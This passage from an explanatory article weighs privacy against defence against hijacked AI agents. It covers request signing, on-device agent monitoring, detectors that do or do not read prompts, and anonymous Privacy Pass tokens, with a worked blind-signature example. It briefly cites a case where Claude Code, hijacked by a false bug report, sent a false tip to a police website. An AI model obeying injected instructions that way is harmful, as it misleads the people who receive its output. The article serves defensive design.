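Signing agents' requests raises a milder form of the same dispute, because Web Bot Auth identifies the companies that run agents and doesn't apply to ordinary browsers. Daniel Gillmor, a longtime technologist for the American Civil Liberties Union, warned the IETF about a fast lane for well-resourced providers. His concern would become much more serious if websites started refusing unsigned requests.

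People who build browsers favour different approaches. Google, the maker of Chrome, is helping to write the signing standard. Eric Rescorla, formerly Firefox's chief technology officer, co-wrote the proposal for anonymous bot authentication.

### Keeping the details on the laptop

Defenders can reduce the harm to privacy by analysing data on the device and sending out only the result, as Agent Detector does. It never reads prompts or file contents, and it removes known kinds of passwords and keys from the commands it records. If an agent uses an unusual web address for its model, the report includes only the server name from that address.

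Even this limited monitoring can intrude on users' privacy. Canale and Soulis point out that hourly reports of an active agent add up to a timeline of when its user works. The limits also reduce what the monitor can detect. Agent Detector can report that Claude Code is running on Alice's laptop, but not that a false bug report has hijacked the agent.

Without prompts, defenders lose some of the best evidence of a hijack. AlignmentCheck, which reads prompts, caught far more attacks than FIGS, which doesn't, although the tests differed.

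A detector could instead read the prompts on the laptop and send only an alarm. The employer would then have to ask Alice for the conversation to check whether the alarm was real. It also couldn't compare her session with similar ones elsewhere, and anyone who took control of the laptop could suppress the alarm.

### An anonymous token, from issue to use

Website operators have a different problem. They want to limit automated visitors, but identifying every visitor would expose many people. The Philadelphia police site that received a false tip from Claude is an example, because witnesses to a murder may have good reasons not to give their names.

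Privacy Pass, a set of IETF standards published in 2024, lets a visitor prove that a trusted organisation has approved them without revealing who they are. Apple has used the technology since 2022 to spare iPhone users some CAPTCHAs. One version uses a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number it cannot read.

Suppose Alice's phone company issues her three tokens a day, and the police site accepts one token per tip. Real keys have more than 600 digits, but the arithmetic also works with small numbers. The company's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33.

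1. **Choosing.** Alice's browser picks a random token, 5, and a secret blinding number, 2.
2. **Blinding.** It calculates 5 × 2³ mod 33 = 7 and sends only the 7 to the phone company.
3. **Signing.** The company checks that Alice has tokens left today. It signs by calculating 7⁷ mod 33 = 28, and sends back 28.
4. **Unblinding.** The browser divides by the blinding number: 28 ÷ 2 = 14. This is a valid signature on the original token.
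5. **Spending.** Alice sends her tip with the token 5 and the signature 14. The police site calculates 14³ mod 33 = 5, which matches the token. It accepts the tip and records the token so that nobody can use it again.

The phone company handled 7 and 28, while the police received 5 and 14. Even if they compared records, they couldn't match the numbers, because a token of 32 and a blinding number of 5, for example, would also have produced 7.

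Alice still needs enough other people to be using tokens. If she is the only person to collect one that day, or if she spends it seconds after getting it, the timing may identify her. The company must also use the same key for all its customers, since a special key for Alice would mark her tokens. And the police could still identify her from her IP address or from what she writes.

Newer designs avoid issuing a separate token for every visit. With an anonymous rate-limited credential, Alice gets one credential that she can use a set number of times on each site. Each time, her browser calculates a tag:

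tag = F(secret in the credential, website, counter)

It also sends a mathematical proof that the credential is valid and the counter is between, say, 1 and 3. The tags look unrelated, so the site can't link her visits. But a fourth visit would have to reuse a counter, producing a tag the site already has, so the site would refuse the visit. Another proposal, anonymous credit tokens, gives the visitor a hidden balance. A website can deduct more for an expensive request, or keep a deposit after abuse, without learning whose balance it is.

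With all of these designs, a defender loses evidence it might want. A hijacked agent on Alice's laptop could spend her tokens on false tips, and the police couldn't warn her or cancel only her tokens. They also couldn't tell that three false tips came from the same machine. The limit would stop one machine from sending thousands of tips, but Claude sent only one, which the limit would have allowed. Criminals could also collect tokens from many hijacked computers or buy them from people willing to sell.

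Anonymous credentials don't settle the dispute over exclusion either, because someone has to decide who gets them. If websites accepted tokens only from Apple and Google, a person with an old Linux laptop could be locked out, much as critics of Web Environment Integrity feared. Websites could also accept tokens from libraries, banks and phone companies, but attackers would then look for the issuer that checked its customers least carefully.
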